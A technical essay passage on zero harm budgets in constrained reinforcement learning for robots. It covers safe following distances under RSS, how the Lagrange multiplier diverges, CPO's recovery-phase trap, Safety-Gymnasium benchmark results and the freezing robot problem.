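The rule about hitting a car from behind becomes a formula for the minimum safe distance:

distance = vρ + ½αρ² + (v + αρ)²/(2b) − u²/(2B)

or zero if the result is negative. Here v is the speed of the car behind and u is the speed of the car in front. The car behind takes a time ρ to respond, during which it may accelerate at up to α. It then brakes at a rate of at least b, while the car in front brakes at a rate of at most B. The first three terms add up to the distance the car behind needs to stop, and the last is the distance the car in front travels while stopping.

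Koopman and colleagues calculate the safe following distance for two cars travelling at 25 metres per second (90 kilometres per hour), with a response time of half a second. If the car behind can brake at 0.6g (0.6 times the acceleration due to gravity) and the car in front brakes at no more than 1g, the safe distance is 40.5 metres. If the car in front might stop instantly, the distance rises to 72.4 metres.

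The proof that the car behind never causes a collision is by induction. The car starts at a safe distance, and a collision can happen only after the distance becomes unsafe. From then on, the car has to respond within ρ and then brake at a rate of at least b until the distance is safe again or it has stopped. By the definition of a safe distance, this prevents a collision. The same argument applies each time the distance becomes unsafe. The proof assumes that the car in front never brakes harder than B and never reverses.

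If every driver follows the rules and the assumptions hold, there are no collisions. *Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving* (2023) extends the proofs to intersections and calls this result conditional safety, because it depends on other vehicles following the rules. *Vision Zero* (2019) proposes a braking system that would help human drivers follow them too, although drivers who wanted full control could turn it off.

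### What RSS keeps and what it gives up

In a CMDP, RSS changes which events have a cost. Suppose the robot in CROSSING had stopped for a good reason and a careless cyclist rode into it. If only collisions the robot causes count, this one has a cost of 0. If every collision while it waits is of this kind, d_min falls from 0.0002 to 0 and a zero budget becomes feasible, although cyclists still collide with the robot on 1 in 5,000 trips.

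Whether the robot is blameless depends on how it came to be there. Mitsch and colleagues defined safety for robots in terms of blame. Their definition of passive safety requires only that the robot has stopped before any collision. They point out that such a robot could stop somewhere dangerous and leave others no chance to avoid it. A stricter definition, passive friendly safety, requires the robot to leave other road users enough room to brake. A robot that stopped directly in front of a fast-moving cyclist would satisfy the first definition but not the second.

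RSS keeps an absolute prohibition on driving closer than the safe distance, no matter how large the reward for a quick delivery. Engineers can check a car's decisions against the rules without driving the 30 billion miles that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues estimate they would need to demonstrate the target fatality rate statistically.

RSS gives up any guarantee about how many people get hurt. Its rule on avoiding accidents requires a car to compensate for other drivers' mistakes when it safely can, but some mistakes leave it no way to do so. The guarantee it does make covers only the car's decisions. For errors in sensing, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues aim for a fatality probability of one in a billion per hour, which is a small positive budget.

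The choice of B also trades safety against usefulness. A higher value protects the car when someone brakes unusually hard, but it requires longer distances, which impede traffic. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge this and want regulators to set the numbers. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) explains that a car guaranteed never to hit the one in front would have to assume the strongest braking of any vehicle in the world. RSS therefore moves much of the decision about acceptable risk from the harm budget to the assumptions about other people.

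Koopman and colleagues examined those assumptions in an Intel-supported project. Intel and Mobileye were using RSS in their test fleet at the time, and Weast worked for Intel, so these critics had no obvious reason to exaggerate its problems. They found that the original distance formula compares only where the cars end up after braking. If the car behind has much better brakes, it can hit the one in front while braking, even if its calculated stopping point is safely behind. They added a term to cover this case.

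The other problems are harder to fix with a formula. A boulder could stop the car in front faster than any brakes could, or the brakes of the car behind could fail. Koopman and colleagues argue that there is always some chance, however small, that a run of bad sensor readings will cause an accident. On ice, where the car behind may brake at only 0.05g, the safe distance in their example rises from 40.5 metres to 695 metres. Even that may not be enough in a steep valley, where the car in front could slide up the far side and back down into the car behind.

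Keeping such distances on a dry summer road would be absurd, so Koopman and colleagues propose dividing driving conditions into many categories, such as flat dry highway or icy hill, and proving safety separately for each. The car would estimate which category it was in and keep the corresponding distance. The proof would hold as long as the estimate was right, but a car that misclassified an icy road as dry would follow much too closely.

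## What a zero budget does to the Lagrange multiplier

With a budget of zero, the dual ascent rule for the Lagrange multiplier λ becomes

λ ← max(0, λ + ηJ_c).

Harm is never negative, so with a zero budget λ can rise but never fall. Wagner and colleagues point this out and conclude that results at a zero budget depend heavily on the starting value of λ. The agent may behave unsafely if λ starts too low and may stay overcautious if it starts too high.

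With a positive budget, a λ that starts too high eventually comes down. Suppose the robot in DOCK has a budget of 0.0005, η is 1,000 and λ starts at 50,000, far more than is needed to make the robot wait. While the robot waits it does no harm, which is 0.0005 below the budget, so λ falls by 0.5 per update. After 84,000 updates λ reaches 8,000, where going Slow becomes worthwhile again. With a budget of zero, λ would stay at 50,000 forever.

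Adding up the updates gives a simple formula for λ at a zero budget:

λ after n updates = starting λ + η × (the sum of the harm measured at each update).

With a zero budget, λ is η times the running total of past harm. If λ must rise from 0 to 8,000 before the robot stops driving, and η is 1,000, the collision rates measured at each update must add up to 8. If each update averages over 1,000 trips, that means about 8,000 collisions, which is a good reason to train in a simulator. With a larger η, λ would reach 8,000 after less harm, but it could also overshoot by more, and it can't come back down.

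### DOCK and CROSSING compared

For a given λ, the robot chooses the action with the highest value of r − λc. When the budget is zero, that highest value is the dual value at λ. It is never lower than the reward of a policy that meets the budget, because the penalty λc is zero for such a policy. The dual problem is to find the λ with the lowest dual value.

| λ | Best action in DOCK | Dual value in DOCK | Best action in CROSSING | Dual value in CROSSING |
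|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Fast | 10 | Fast | 10 |
| 1,000 | Slow | 7 | Slow | 7 |
| 8,000 | Slow or Wait | 0 | Slow | 0 |
| 10,000 | Wait | 0 | Slow or Wait | −2 |
| 100,000 | Wait | 0 | Wait | −20 |

In DOCK, the dual value falls to 0 at λ = 8,000 and stays there for all larger λ. Waiting is the only policy that meets the budget, and its reward is also 0, so every λ of 8,000 or more is optimal.

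Waiting also has a penalty in CROSSING. It becomes the best action at λ = 10,000, and beyond that the dual value falls without limit, by 0.0002 per unit of λ. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, describe the same two symptoms of an infeasible problem: an optimal dual value of minus infinity and an infinite multiplier.

We can trace dual ascent in both versions by starting λ at 0, setting η to 1,000 and measuring harm exactly. The robot first goes Fast, which raises λ by 10 per update. Slow becomes better once λ passes about 222, so the robot switches after 23 updates, when λ is 230. After that, λ rises by 1 per update.

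In DOCK, λ reaches 8,000 after 7,793 updates. The robot then starts waiting, so harm drops to zero and λ stops rising. At exactly 8,000, waiting and going Slow tie, so the robot might go Slow once more. In CROSSING, going Slow is still better than waiting at 8,000, so λ keeps rising and reaches 10,000 after 9,793 updates. The robot then waits, but waiting still causes 0.0002 collisions per trip, so λ rises by 0.2 per update forever. After another million updates, λ is about 210,000 and the robot is still waiting.

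The extra 200,000 would make no difference to an algorithm that could compute the best action exactly, but it can be a serious problem for a neural network learning from samples. At a λ of 210,000, one collision outweighs more than 26,000 slow deliveries, so random variation in the number of collisions can easily hide any information about reward.

The multiplier's rate of increase, however, can be used to calculate the policy's harm. Dividing the 0.2 per update by η gives 0.0002, which is d_min in CROSSING. With a trained network, the same calculation gives the harm of the learned policy, which may be higher than d_min.

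### When no finite multiplier is enough

A zero budget can be feasible and still have no finite optimal multiplier. Suppose a robot chooses its speed v, earns a reward of v and causes an expected harm of kv², where k is a positive constant. Standing still is harmless, so the budget is feasible. For a given λ, the robot maximises

v − λkv².

The best speed is 1/(2λk), and the dual value is 1/(4λk). As λ grows, the dual value approaches 0, the reward for standing still, but never reaches it because the robot keeps moving at every finite λ.

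When k is 0.001, a λ of 500 gives a speed of 1, a λ of 5,000 gives 0.1 and a λ of 50,000 gives 0.01. Each tenfold increase in λ cuts the speed by a factor of 10 and the harm by a factor of 100. Because harm shrinks faster than reward, some speed is always low enough to be worth the penalty.

Dual ascent therefore never converges. After n updates, λ is roughly the cube root of 3ηn/(4k). With η at 1,000, λ takes about 167,000 updates to reach 5,000 and about 167 million to reach 50,000.

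The difference between this robot and the one in DOCK is easiest to see on a graph of the best achievable reward against the harm budget. Paternain and colleagues call this the perturbation function. They prove that it is concave, meaning that each extra unit of budget adds no more reward than the one before. They use this to show that the reward problem and its dual have the same optimal value when Slater's condition holds. The optimal multiplier is the slope of the graph at the chosen budget.

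In DOCK, a robot with a small budget d can go Slow on some trips and wait on the others, which earns 8,000d, so the graph of best reward against budget has a slope of 8,000 near zero. The graph ends at d = 0 because no policy has negative harm, so a steeper line through that endpoint also stays above the graph. Every λ above 8,000 is therefore optimal too. For the robot that chooses its speed, the best reward is √(d/k), whose graph is vertical at zero. In CROSSING, the graph starts at d = 0.0002, so it has no point at zero.

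The vertical slope can't occur when there are finitely many states and actions. *A Near-Optimal Primal-Dual Method for Off-Policy Learning in CMDP* formulates such a CMDP as a linear program, and a linear program that has an optimal solution always has finite optimal multipliers. So if a zero budget is feasible, some finite λ works, even without Slater's condition. Real robots usually choose from a continuous range of speeds and forces, so this guarantee doesn't apply to them.

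### Policies that never rule out an action

In the trace for DOCK, we assumed that the robot stops going Slow completely once λ passes 8,000. But many learning algorithms use a softmax policy, which gives every action a positive probability. The policy scores each action and chooses it with probability proportional to e^(score/τ), where the temperature τ is a positive number.

Let the score be r − λc and fix τ at 1. Once λ is well above 8,000, the probability of going Slow in DOCK is about e^(8 − λ/1,000). This is small but never zero, so λ keeps rising. With η at 1,000, it rises by about the same amount, e^(8 − λ/1,000), at each update, which gives

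λ ≈ 8,000 + 1,000 log(n/1,000)

after a large number of updates n. It is about 14,900 after a million updates and 17,200 after ten million. Every further tenfold increase in training adds about 2,300.

The multiplier has no limit here, even though the problem is feasible and has a finite optimal multiplier. Meanwhile the expected harm falls to about 1/n per trip, or one in a million after a million updates. Those small risks add up to an infinite total, so λ never stops rising. (This depends on the fixed temperature. If the temperature falls fast enough during training, the total can be finite and λ can settle.)

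A rising λ is therefore weak evidence that a budget is infeasible. It is stronger evidence if the rise per update levels off at a positive number instead of continuing to shrink. After a million updates, the rise per update is about 0.001 for the softmax policy in DOCK and a constant 0.2 for the waiting robot in CROSSING. But if the least achievable harm were one in a billion, the graph of λ would look like that of a feasible budget for hundreds of millions of updates.

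### The Slater bound near zero

The upper limit on λ from Ding and colleagues has a short proof. Let π̄ be a policy whose harm is below the budget by a margin ξ, let π* be the best policy within the budget, and let λ* be the optimal multiplier. At any λ, the dual value is at least J_r(π̄) + λξ, because that is what π̄ scores. At λ*, the dual value equals J_r(π*). Therefore

λ* ≤ (J_r(π*) − J_r(π̄))/ξ.

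As the budget approaches zero, so does the margin. Whether the limit on λ* then grows depends on how quickly the difference in reward shrinks. In DOCK, with a small budget d and Wait as π̄, the difference is 8,000d and the margin is d, so the limit is 8,000 however small d is. For the robot that chooses its speed, the limit is 1/√(kd), which grows without bound as d approaches zero. With k at 0.001, it is 10,000 when d is 0.00001 and 100,000 when d is a hundred times smaller. The true λ* is half the limit for both budgets.

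In CROSSING, λ* is 10,000 for every budget strictly between 0.0002 and 0.001, and no optimal multiplier exists for any budget below 0.0002. A designer who tightened the budget step by step and watched λ* would get no warning before the problem became infeasible.

In practice the designer doesn't know J_r(π*) and has to use a cruder limit on λ. *Provably Efficient Primal-Dual Method for CMDPs with Non-stationary Objectives and Constraints* (Ding and Lavaei, 2023) uses H/ξ, where H is the number of steps in an episode and each step earns a reward of at most 1. The equivalent for the robot in DOCK is its highest possible reward divided by the budget, or 10/d. This is 10,000 for a budget of 0.001, a million for 0.00001, and infinite for zero. With a zero budget, the theorem therefore gives the designer no finite range to search, even though a λ of 8,000 is enough in DOCK.

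The same problem affects other guarantees that contain λ. Paternain and colleagues show that replacing arbitrary policies with a flexible enough family, such as neural networks, loses almost nothing. Their bound on the loss includes the optimal multiplier for a slightly stricter constraint. At a zero budget no policy can meet the stricter constraint, so its multiplier is infinite and the bound is useless. They also bound the number of dual updates needed to get within ε of the best value, apart from some fixed errors. This bound is (λ₀ − λ*)²/(2ηε), where λ₀ is the starting value, so it is also useful only if λ* is finite.

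The paper's own experiment leaves some slack. An agent has to cross a river by one of two bridges, and the shorter route uses the unsafe one. The constraint requires the agent to avoid the unsafe bridge with 99% probability, and it learns to take the safe bridge. A requirement of 100% would still have been feasible, since the agent could always take the safe bridge, but Slater's condition would have failed.

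### How much data zero violation takes

So far the algorithm has known the exact harm of each policy. If it has to learn from data, slack also affects how much data it needs. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Li and Yang, 2026) compares two goals. In both, the agent's reward must be within ε of the best possible, with high probability. The strict goal also requires the agent to stay within the budget, while the relaxed one lets it exceed the budget by up to ε.

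With S states, A actions and H steps per episode, the numbers of training episodes they need are, up to constants and logarithmic factors,

strict: SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²)

relaxed: SAH³/ε²

where ζ is the largest margin any policy achieves, d − d_min. The strict goal takes H²/ζ² times as many episodes. For an episode of 100 steps and a ζ of 0.1, that is a million times as many.

The strict bound depends on the slack, which can be much smaller than the budget. In CROSSING, cutting the budget by a factor of 4, from 0.0012 to 0.0003, cuts the slack by a factor of 10, from 0.001 to 0.0001, and multiplies the strict bound by 100. No algorithm can remove this dependence in general. Earlier researchers had proved a lower bound with the same 1/ζ² factor for learners that can sample any action in any state, and Liu and colleagues argue that it must also hold for agents that learn by acting, because their task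 is at least as hard.

The paper's relaxed method avoids the 1/ζ² dependence by setting the budget to d + ε/2. If the original budget is feasible, the looser one has slack of at least ε/2, which is enough for the algorithm. The paper's theorems assume a positive budget, so they don't cover d = 0, but the same method applied to a zero budget would use a budget of ε/2.

The proof in *A Near-Optimal Primal-Dual Method for Off-Policy Learning in CMDP* that no algorithm can guarantee zero violation without Slater's condition also puts a number on the shortfall. For every algorithm that learns from a fixed set of data, there is some CMDP on which its expected violation is at least of the order of

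√(SC/((1 − γ)³N))

or 1/(1 − γ), whichever is smaller. Here N is the number of samples and C measures how poorly the data cover the situations that the best policy meets. Quadrupling the data halves this lower bound but never brings it to zero.

That theorem doesn't establish that the same 1/√N rate applies to a problem like DOCK. It allows quantities in the constraint to be positive or negative, so good outcomes can offset bad ones, and the learner may have to estimate a close balance between them. But when costs are never negative and the budget is zero, a single harmful outcome is enough to rule out an action, as in the barrier method.

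A guarantee without slack is also possible if the designer accepts some harm during training. Ding and Lavaei study environments that change over time, and one of their two sets of assumptions requires only that the constraints stay feasible and that the designer knows how much they can change in each stretch of training. This covers a feasible zero budget if we rewrite harm as a utility that has to reach its maximum. With finitely many states and actions and a fixed total amount of change, their best bound on total violation grows as M^(3/4) over M episodes. The bound on the average per episode therefore shrinks as M^(−1/4), so reducing it by a factor of 10 takes 10,000 times as many episodes. With slack, the bound on the total grows more slowly, as M^(2/3), but it is also divided by the slack.

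### A cap turns a prohibition into a price

The simplest way to stop λ from growing without limit is to cap it. P3O, which Wagner and colleagues compare with their own algorithm, raises its multiplier steadily to a fixed upper limit. Theoretical algorithms often have a cap too. The algorithm in *A Near-Optimal Primal-Dual Method for Off-Policy Learning in CMDP* keeps the sum of its multipliers below 8/φ, where φ is a measure of the slack. At a zero budget this formula gives no finite number, so the designer has to choose the cap some other way.

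Once λ reaches a cap Λ and stays there, the agent maximises r − Λc, the fixed-penalty objective that harm budgets were supposed to replace. The agent will accept any risk that earns more than Λ units of reward per unit of extra expected harm.

Suppose the cap Λ is 9,000. In DOCK, going Slow is worth 8 − 9 = −1 and waiting is worth 0, so the robot waits and meets the budget. In CROSSING, going Slow is also worth −1, but waiting is worth −1.8, so the robot goes Slow on every trip and causes five times as many collisions as it would by waiting. A cap of 12,000 would make it wait in both versions and would also stop the multiplier from rising endlessly in CROSSING. But the designer has to know the rewards and risks of every alternative to know that 12,000 is enough.

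The designer also has to know that the rewards won't change. Suppose the robot in DOCK starts carrying urgent medicine, and the reward for a slow delivery rises from 8 to 12. With λ capped at 9,000, going Slow is now worth 3 after the penalty, so the robot sets off. Under uncapped dual ascent, it would also set off at first, but the resulting harm would push λ up to 12,000, and the robot would go back to waiting. A prohibition on harm shouldn't depend on how valuable the parcel is, but the cap makes it do so.

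For the robot that chooses its speed, every cap permits some harm. With k at 0.001 and Λ at 50,000, the robot moves at a speed of 0.01 and causes an expected harm of one in ten million, which may be acceptable but still exceeds the budget of zero.

In *Sufficiently Accurate Model Learning for Planning*, Zhang, Paternain and Ribeiro (2021) train models that predict how a machine will move, and constrain the prediction error where accuracy matters most, such as close to the ground when a drone is landing. They warn that adding these errors to the training objective with arbitrary fixed weights instead would guarantee nothing about how large the errors will be. A cap on λ is also an arbitrary weight unless the designer can show that it is high enough.

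### Regularisation and PID control

Another repair adds a small penalty on λ itself to the dual problem. If the penalty is ρλ²/2, where ρ is a small positive number, the update at a zero budget becomes

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_c − ρλ)).

The multiplier now decays in proportion to its size, so it can fall. It settles where average harm equals ρλ, which is a positive harm budget that the designer never chose directly.

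With ρ at 10⁻⁸, the leak works well in CROSSING. Waiting causes 0.0002 collisions per trip, so λ settles at 0.0002/10⁻⁸ = 20,000 instead of growing without limit. This is above the 10,000 needed to make the robot wait.

In DOCK, the same leak undoes a good solution. Ordinary dual ascent would have kept the robot waiting forever. With the leak, λ falls while the robot waits, because harm is zero. Once λ drops below 8,000, the robot goes Slow, which pushes λ back up. Average harm has to equal ρ × 8,000 = 0.00008, so the robot goes Slow on 8% of its trips.

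PID control is a remedy for a different problem, the tendency of cost and λ to oscillate. Engineers use it to keep a measured quantity, such as an oven's temperature, close to a target. It combines responses to the current error (proportional), the accumulated error (integral) and the rate at which the measurement is changing (derivative). Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, observe that ordinary dual ascent uses only the integral part. The penalty builds up after harm has been too high for a while and takes time to come down again, which is why the oscillation tends to occur.

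Stooke and colleagues add proportional and derivative terms to the ordinary update rule for λ, which uses only an integral term, so that λ responds immediately when harm rises. In one task, a simulated robot with a cost limit of 200 oscillated throughout training under the ordinary rule. PID control damped the oscillations and greatly reduced violations. It is an improvement for positive budgets. The convergence proofs for the ordinary method assume that λ changes more slowly than the policy, and Stooke and colleagues note that the agent may therefore pass through many unsafe policies before the penalty takes full effect.

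PID control helps much less at a zero budget. The proportional part can fall when harm falls, so λ no longer has to stay at its highest value. But the robot in DOCK keeps waiting only if λ stays at 8,000 or more while harm stays at zero. The proportional and derivative parts are then both zero, so the integral part alone must be at least 8,000, which requires accumulating the same harm as before. In CROSSING, the integral part still rises by 0.2 per update. Wagner and colleagues describe PID methods as reducing oscillations "when overshooting the safety target is possible", which it isn't at a zero budget because no policy can cause less than zero harm.

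## How agents end up doing nothing

With a zero budget, the robot in DOCK ends up waiting on every trip. Waiting is the only harmless action, so the algorithm has solved the problem correctly, even though the robot looks broken.

An agent can also end up doing nothing when a harmless policy would do the job. Suppose the owner of the loading bay builds a fenced lane to the customers' doors. The robot can't meet anyone in the lane, and it earns 5 for each trip. The best harmless policy is now to use the lane, so if the robot still waits, training has failed.

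The two robots behave identically but need different remedies. A better algorithm won't help the robot without the lane, so the designer has to change its surroundings or accept some risk. For the robot with the lane, the fault is in the algorithm, and raising the budget would mean accepting collisions with people instead of fixing it.

For a small problem, a designer can tell which situation applies by deleting every action with k* above zero and solving what remains for reward alone. If the best remaining policy earns no more than waiting does, the zero budget itself causes the inaction. This calculation can't be done for most simulated robots. But if anyone finds a policy that is both useful and harmless, another robot's inaction on the same task must be a failure of learning.

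### How CPO misses a safe route

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) changes its policy in small steps. Each new policy must lie within a trust region, the set of policies whose action probabilities are close to the current policy's. CPO measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, averaged over the states the agent visits. From the policies in this region that meet the budget, CPO chooses the one with the highest reward. If none meet it, CPO enters a recovery phase, in which it ignores reward and chooses the policy with the least harm.

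Wagner and colleagues give an example with two decisions in which the recovery phase goes wrong. In a version adapted to a delivery robot, the robot is in a depot and can stay inside or go out, and going out earns a reward of 1. Once outside, it can cross a car park, with a 0.1 chance of a collision, or follow a fenced path, with no chance of one. Let p be the probability that it goes out and q the probability that it crosses the car park once outside. Its reward is p and its expected harm is 0.1pq. The best policy has p = 1 and q = 0, which earns the full reward and causes no harm.

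Suppose p and q both start at 0.5. The expected harm is 0.025, so CPO has to reduce it. It can lower q, which teaches the robot to use the fenced path, or lower p, which teaches it to stay in the depot. Lowering p also reduces reward, but the recovery phase ignores reward, so CPO lowers both.

Updates can never raise p again, because each one picks the least harmful policy in the trust region. If a policy in the region has a higher p, a policy with the same q but the current p is closer to the current policy, so it is also in the region. It also causes less harm, because the robot goes out less often.

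This argument holds only if q stays above zero, which it always does. The KL divergence is infinite if a new policy gives zero probability to an action that the old policy might take, so no update can rule out the car park completely. Harm therefore never reaches zero, so no reachable policy meets a zero budget and the recovery phase never ends.

We can work out where the robot ends up if each update is very small and we ignore discounting. Throughout the recovery phase, the quantity

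p(1 − q)/(1 − p)

stays constant. It starts at 0.5. As q shrinks towards zero, p/(1 − p) has to approach 0.5, so p approaches 1/3. The robot has learned to use the fenced path but goes out on only a third of its trips. If q had started at 0.9, p would have ended at 1/11, and if q had started at 0.99, p would have ended at about 1/100. The more recklessly the robot behaves outside at the start of training, the closer it comes to a do-nothing policy.

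A small positive budget would remove the trap. With a budget of 0.001, the recovery phase would end as soon as a policy within reach had an expected harm of 0.001 or less. CPO would then maximize reward within the budget, and p could rise while q kept falling.

A Lagrangian method never ignores reward, but it can get stuck in a similar way. With a penalty of λ per collision, going out is worth 1 − 0.1λq. If λ is 50 and q is 0.5, this is −1.5, so the robot learns to stay inside. Going out would become worthwhile if q fell below 0.2, but the robot can practise using the fenced path only when it is outside, and it goes out less and less. With a zero budget, λ can't decrease to make going out worthwhile again.

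In practice, CPO can leave the recovery phase because it estimates harm from a batch of episodes. If a batch happens to contain no collisions, the budget appears to be met and CPO goes back to pursuing reward. Wagner and colleagues measured the angle between each update and the direction that would increase reward fastest. They used Car Circle, a task in which a simulated car earns reward by driving round a circle without leaving a marked area. For CPO and a related method called C-TRPO, the angles were mostly around 90 degrees or more, so the updates left reward unchanged or reduced it. For their own method, SB-TRPO, most were between 60 and 70 degrees.

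### Benchmark results at a limit of zero

Wagner and colleagues compared SB-TRPO with ten existing algorithms, all with a cost limit of zero. SB-TRPO requires each update to achieve only a fixed fraction of the largest available reduction in harm, 75% in the main experiments, so that the update can also improve reward. The seven *Safety-Gymnasium* tasks included five navigation tasks at level 2, which has the most hazards, and two that required a robot to move forward without breaking a speed limit. Each algorithm trained for 20 million steps from each of five random starting points.

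In Point Goal, a small robot has to reach a goal without entering hazards or disturbing vases. These are the results for SB-TRPO and six of the ten other algorithms:

| Algorithm | Reward | Cost | Episodes without a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUP | 7.2 | 110 | 15% |
| FOCOPS | 6.5 | 88 | 34% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2.8 | 42 | 47% |
| SB-TRPO | 2.4 | 18 | 68% |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.11 | 17 | 79% |
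| CPO | −1.5 | 9.3 | 86% |
| C-TRPO | −2.5 | 8.7 | 88% |

CUP and FOCOPS, two other methods for constrained updates, earned the most reward and broke the constraint in most episodes. CPO and C-TRPO earned negative rewards. The robot gains reward for moving towards the goal and loses it for moving away, so a negative total means that it tended to retreat. CPO's robot earned less reward and did more harm than a robot parked clear of the hazards, which would have earned about zero and done no harm.

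SB-TRPO earned almost as much reward as PPO-Lagrangian and incurred less than half the cost. The difference in reward is well within the variation between PPO-Lagrangian's own runs. But SB-TRPO's robot still violated the constraint in 32% of episodes, more than twice as often as CPO's. Episodes with a violation tended to have high costs, averaging about 56 for SB-TRPO and 66 for CPO (the average cost divided by the share of episodes with a violation). If each violation were an injury, nobody would deploy either robot, despite SB-TRPO's higher reward.

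The same pattern appeared on the other hard tasks. On each of the two Goal tasks and the two Push tasks, where a robot must push a box to a target, the safest algorithm avoided violations in 84% to 93% of episodes but earned a negative reward. Wagner and colleagues point out that a robot in these tasks incurs a cost only when it touches a hazard, so it learns very little from a near miss.

Some of the inactivity was clearly unnecessary. On Car Circle, CPO and SB-TRPO both avoided violations in 99% of episodes, but CPO earned a reward of 0.96 and SB-TRPO earned 7.5. On Hopper Velocity, in which a one-legged robot hops forward under a speed limit, C-TRPO earned 4.2 with almost no violations, while CPO and SB-TRPO earned 880 and 860 with equally few. C-TRPO's robot could therefore have moved much more without breaking the speed limit, and CPO can do well on some tasks with a harm budget of zero.

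Videos of the trained policies show the behaviour behind the low rewards. On Car Circle, the CPO and C-TRPO agents shuffled back and forth near the centre instead of driving round. On Car Goal, they kept away from the area containing the goal and the hazards. On Swimmer Velocity, they sometimes swam backwards or stayed still.

On Swimmer Velocity, P3O earned more than twice as much reward as SB-TRPO, but it avoided violations in 88% of episodes, compared with 98% for SB-TRPO. When Wagner and colleagues varied SB-TRPO's required fraction between 0.6 and 0.9, higher values gave safer policies with less reward, and the tradeoff was almost linear. The designer therefore still has to choose how much reward to give up for safety, even though the official limit is zero.

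Longer training might reduce the remaining violations. On an additional task, Point Button, SB-TRPO kept improving in reward and safety when Wagner and colleagues trained it for more than twice as long. They still recommend adding safeguards when such a robot is in use.

### Raising the limit to 15

If a zero limit causes inactivity, a looser limit should get the robots moving. Wagner and colleagues retrained four of the algorithms on four tasks with a limit of 15. They reported "safe reward", an average in which any episode with a violation counts as zero. These are the results for CPO:

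| Task | Safe reward, limit 0 | No violation, limit 0 | Safe reward, limit 15 | No violation, limit 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car Circle | 0.96 | 99% | 8.3 | 54% |
| Point Push | −1.2 | 77% | 0.24 | 61% |
| Point Goal | −1.3 | 86% | 0.29 | 69% |
| Swimmer Velocity | −3.8 | 99% | 0.0014 | 0.1% |

At the higher limit, CPO's robot started doing something useful on the first three tasks but broke the constraint far more often. C-TRPO changed in the same way, and its safe reward on Car Circle rose from 0.54 to 11. TRPO-Lagrangian responded less consistently. On Point Goal it became slightly safer, but its reward fell.

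Wagner and colleagues conclude that on the easier tasks the algorithms used up the extra allowance without earning much more reward. That doesn't fit their own results for CPO and C-TRPO on Car Circle. The Swimmer Velocity figures are inconclusive, because when almost every episode includes a violation, the safe reward is close to zero however far the robot swims.

Their results show that a single limit has very different effects on different tasks. They estimate that learning requires a cost of about 17 per episode on the hardest navigation tasks, about 10 on Point Push, and well below 1 on the circle and speed-limit tasks. A limit of 15 is therefore fairly strict on Point Goal and extremely loose on Swimmer Velocity, where a robot can speed in almost every episode and stay within the limit.

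### Other attempts to reach zero

In *AutoCost*, He, Zhao and Liu (2023) trained CPO and PPO-Lagrangian on Safety Gym, the predecessor of *Safety-Gymnasium*. The average cost fell to 0.5 when that was the limit, but with a limit of zero, both algorithms kept violating the constraint even after training had settled.

He and colleagues then tried negative limits, which no policy can meet. CPO came close to zero violations at −0.1 and reached zero at −1, but its reward dropped sharply in both cases. They explain that a negative limit makes CPO consider only the constraint, in effect keeping it permanently in the recovery phase. With a limit of zero, CPO can still leave that phase when a batch of episodes happens to contain no violations.

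Negative limits didn't noticeably change the robot's behaviour in the PPO-Lagrangian runs, even though with a limit of −0.1, dual ascent adds an extra 0.1η to λ at every update, including when the robot does no harm.

He and colleagues had more success when they changed the cost. They first penalized the robot for every step that brought it closer to the nearest hazard, which warned it before it touched anything. PPO-Lagrangian then came close to zero violations with a good reward. CPO reached zero quickly, but its reward was lower. None of their hand-designed costs worked well for both algorithms, so they searched for one automatically.

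Their search used a neural network with 41 parameters to calculate an additional cost. It started with 50 random versions of the network, trained robots with each, kept the best 10% and randomly changed those for the next round. The search used only one task, but the resulting cost also worked with other tasks, robots and obstacles. In every environment they tested, the trained robots had no measured violations and earned about as much reward as robots trained without the additional cost. This is good evidence that useful and nearly harmless policies existed for those tasks and that the original algorithms had failed to find them.

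Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) reached a similar result with a planner in *Reinforcement Learning in a Safety-Embedded MDP with Trajectory Optimization*. They trained several algorithms on the Safety Gym Push tasks with a limit of zero instead of the usual 25. The Lagrangian methods could not achieve a reasonable reward, which Yang and colleagues blame on unstable training.

In their own method, the learned policy only chooses where the robot should go next. A separate planner finds a path there that avoids the obstacles, so the learned policy can focus on reward. On the two hardest Push tasks, the robot succeeded in more than half of the episodes with very few violations. Its success rate was about 20 times that of the strongest competitors with similar safety. The planner had an advantage over the other algorithms because it used measurements of the obstacles' positions and assumed that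 the obstacles stayed still. Even so, the result suggests that an agent can be safe on Push tasks without the negative rewards that the safest algorithms received.

A limit of zero is still unusual in this field. *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* (Simsir, Demiray and Oguz, 2026) tests a new algorithm on ten *Safety-Gymnasium* tasks with a limit of 25. Only one of the competing algorithms it includes, RESPO, is designed to keep cost at zero. The new algorithm would need modification to run at a limit of zero, because its rule for updating the multiplier divides by the limit.

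### The freezing robot problem

Robots that plan paths through crowds can stop moving even when they don't use reinforcement learning. *Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) named this the freezing robot problem. Once a crowd becomes complex enough, the planning software classifies every forward path as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes unnecessary manoeuvres.

Suppose a robot has to keep its centre at least half a metre from everyone in a corridor. Three people are walking towards it, evenly spaced across a width of 4 metres. Each blocks 1 metre of that width, leaving 1 metre free. But the robot doesn't know exactly where they will walk. If it allows for each person drifting sideways at up to 0.2 metres per second, each blocked strip widens by 0.4 metres every second, and after 0.83 seconds the three strips together cover the whole corridor and leave the robot no way through.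 Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2018) call this an uncertainty explosion in *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds*.

Better predictions would help with three people, but not with five spaced 0.8 metres apart. Even if the robot knows exactly where each of them will walk, every gap is narrower than the 1 metre it needs. Fan and colleagues explain that a robot with perfect predictions will still stop or take a long detour if it doesn't expect people to make room. Trautman and Krause likewise conclude that the predictions and their uncertainty have little to do with the problem.

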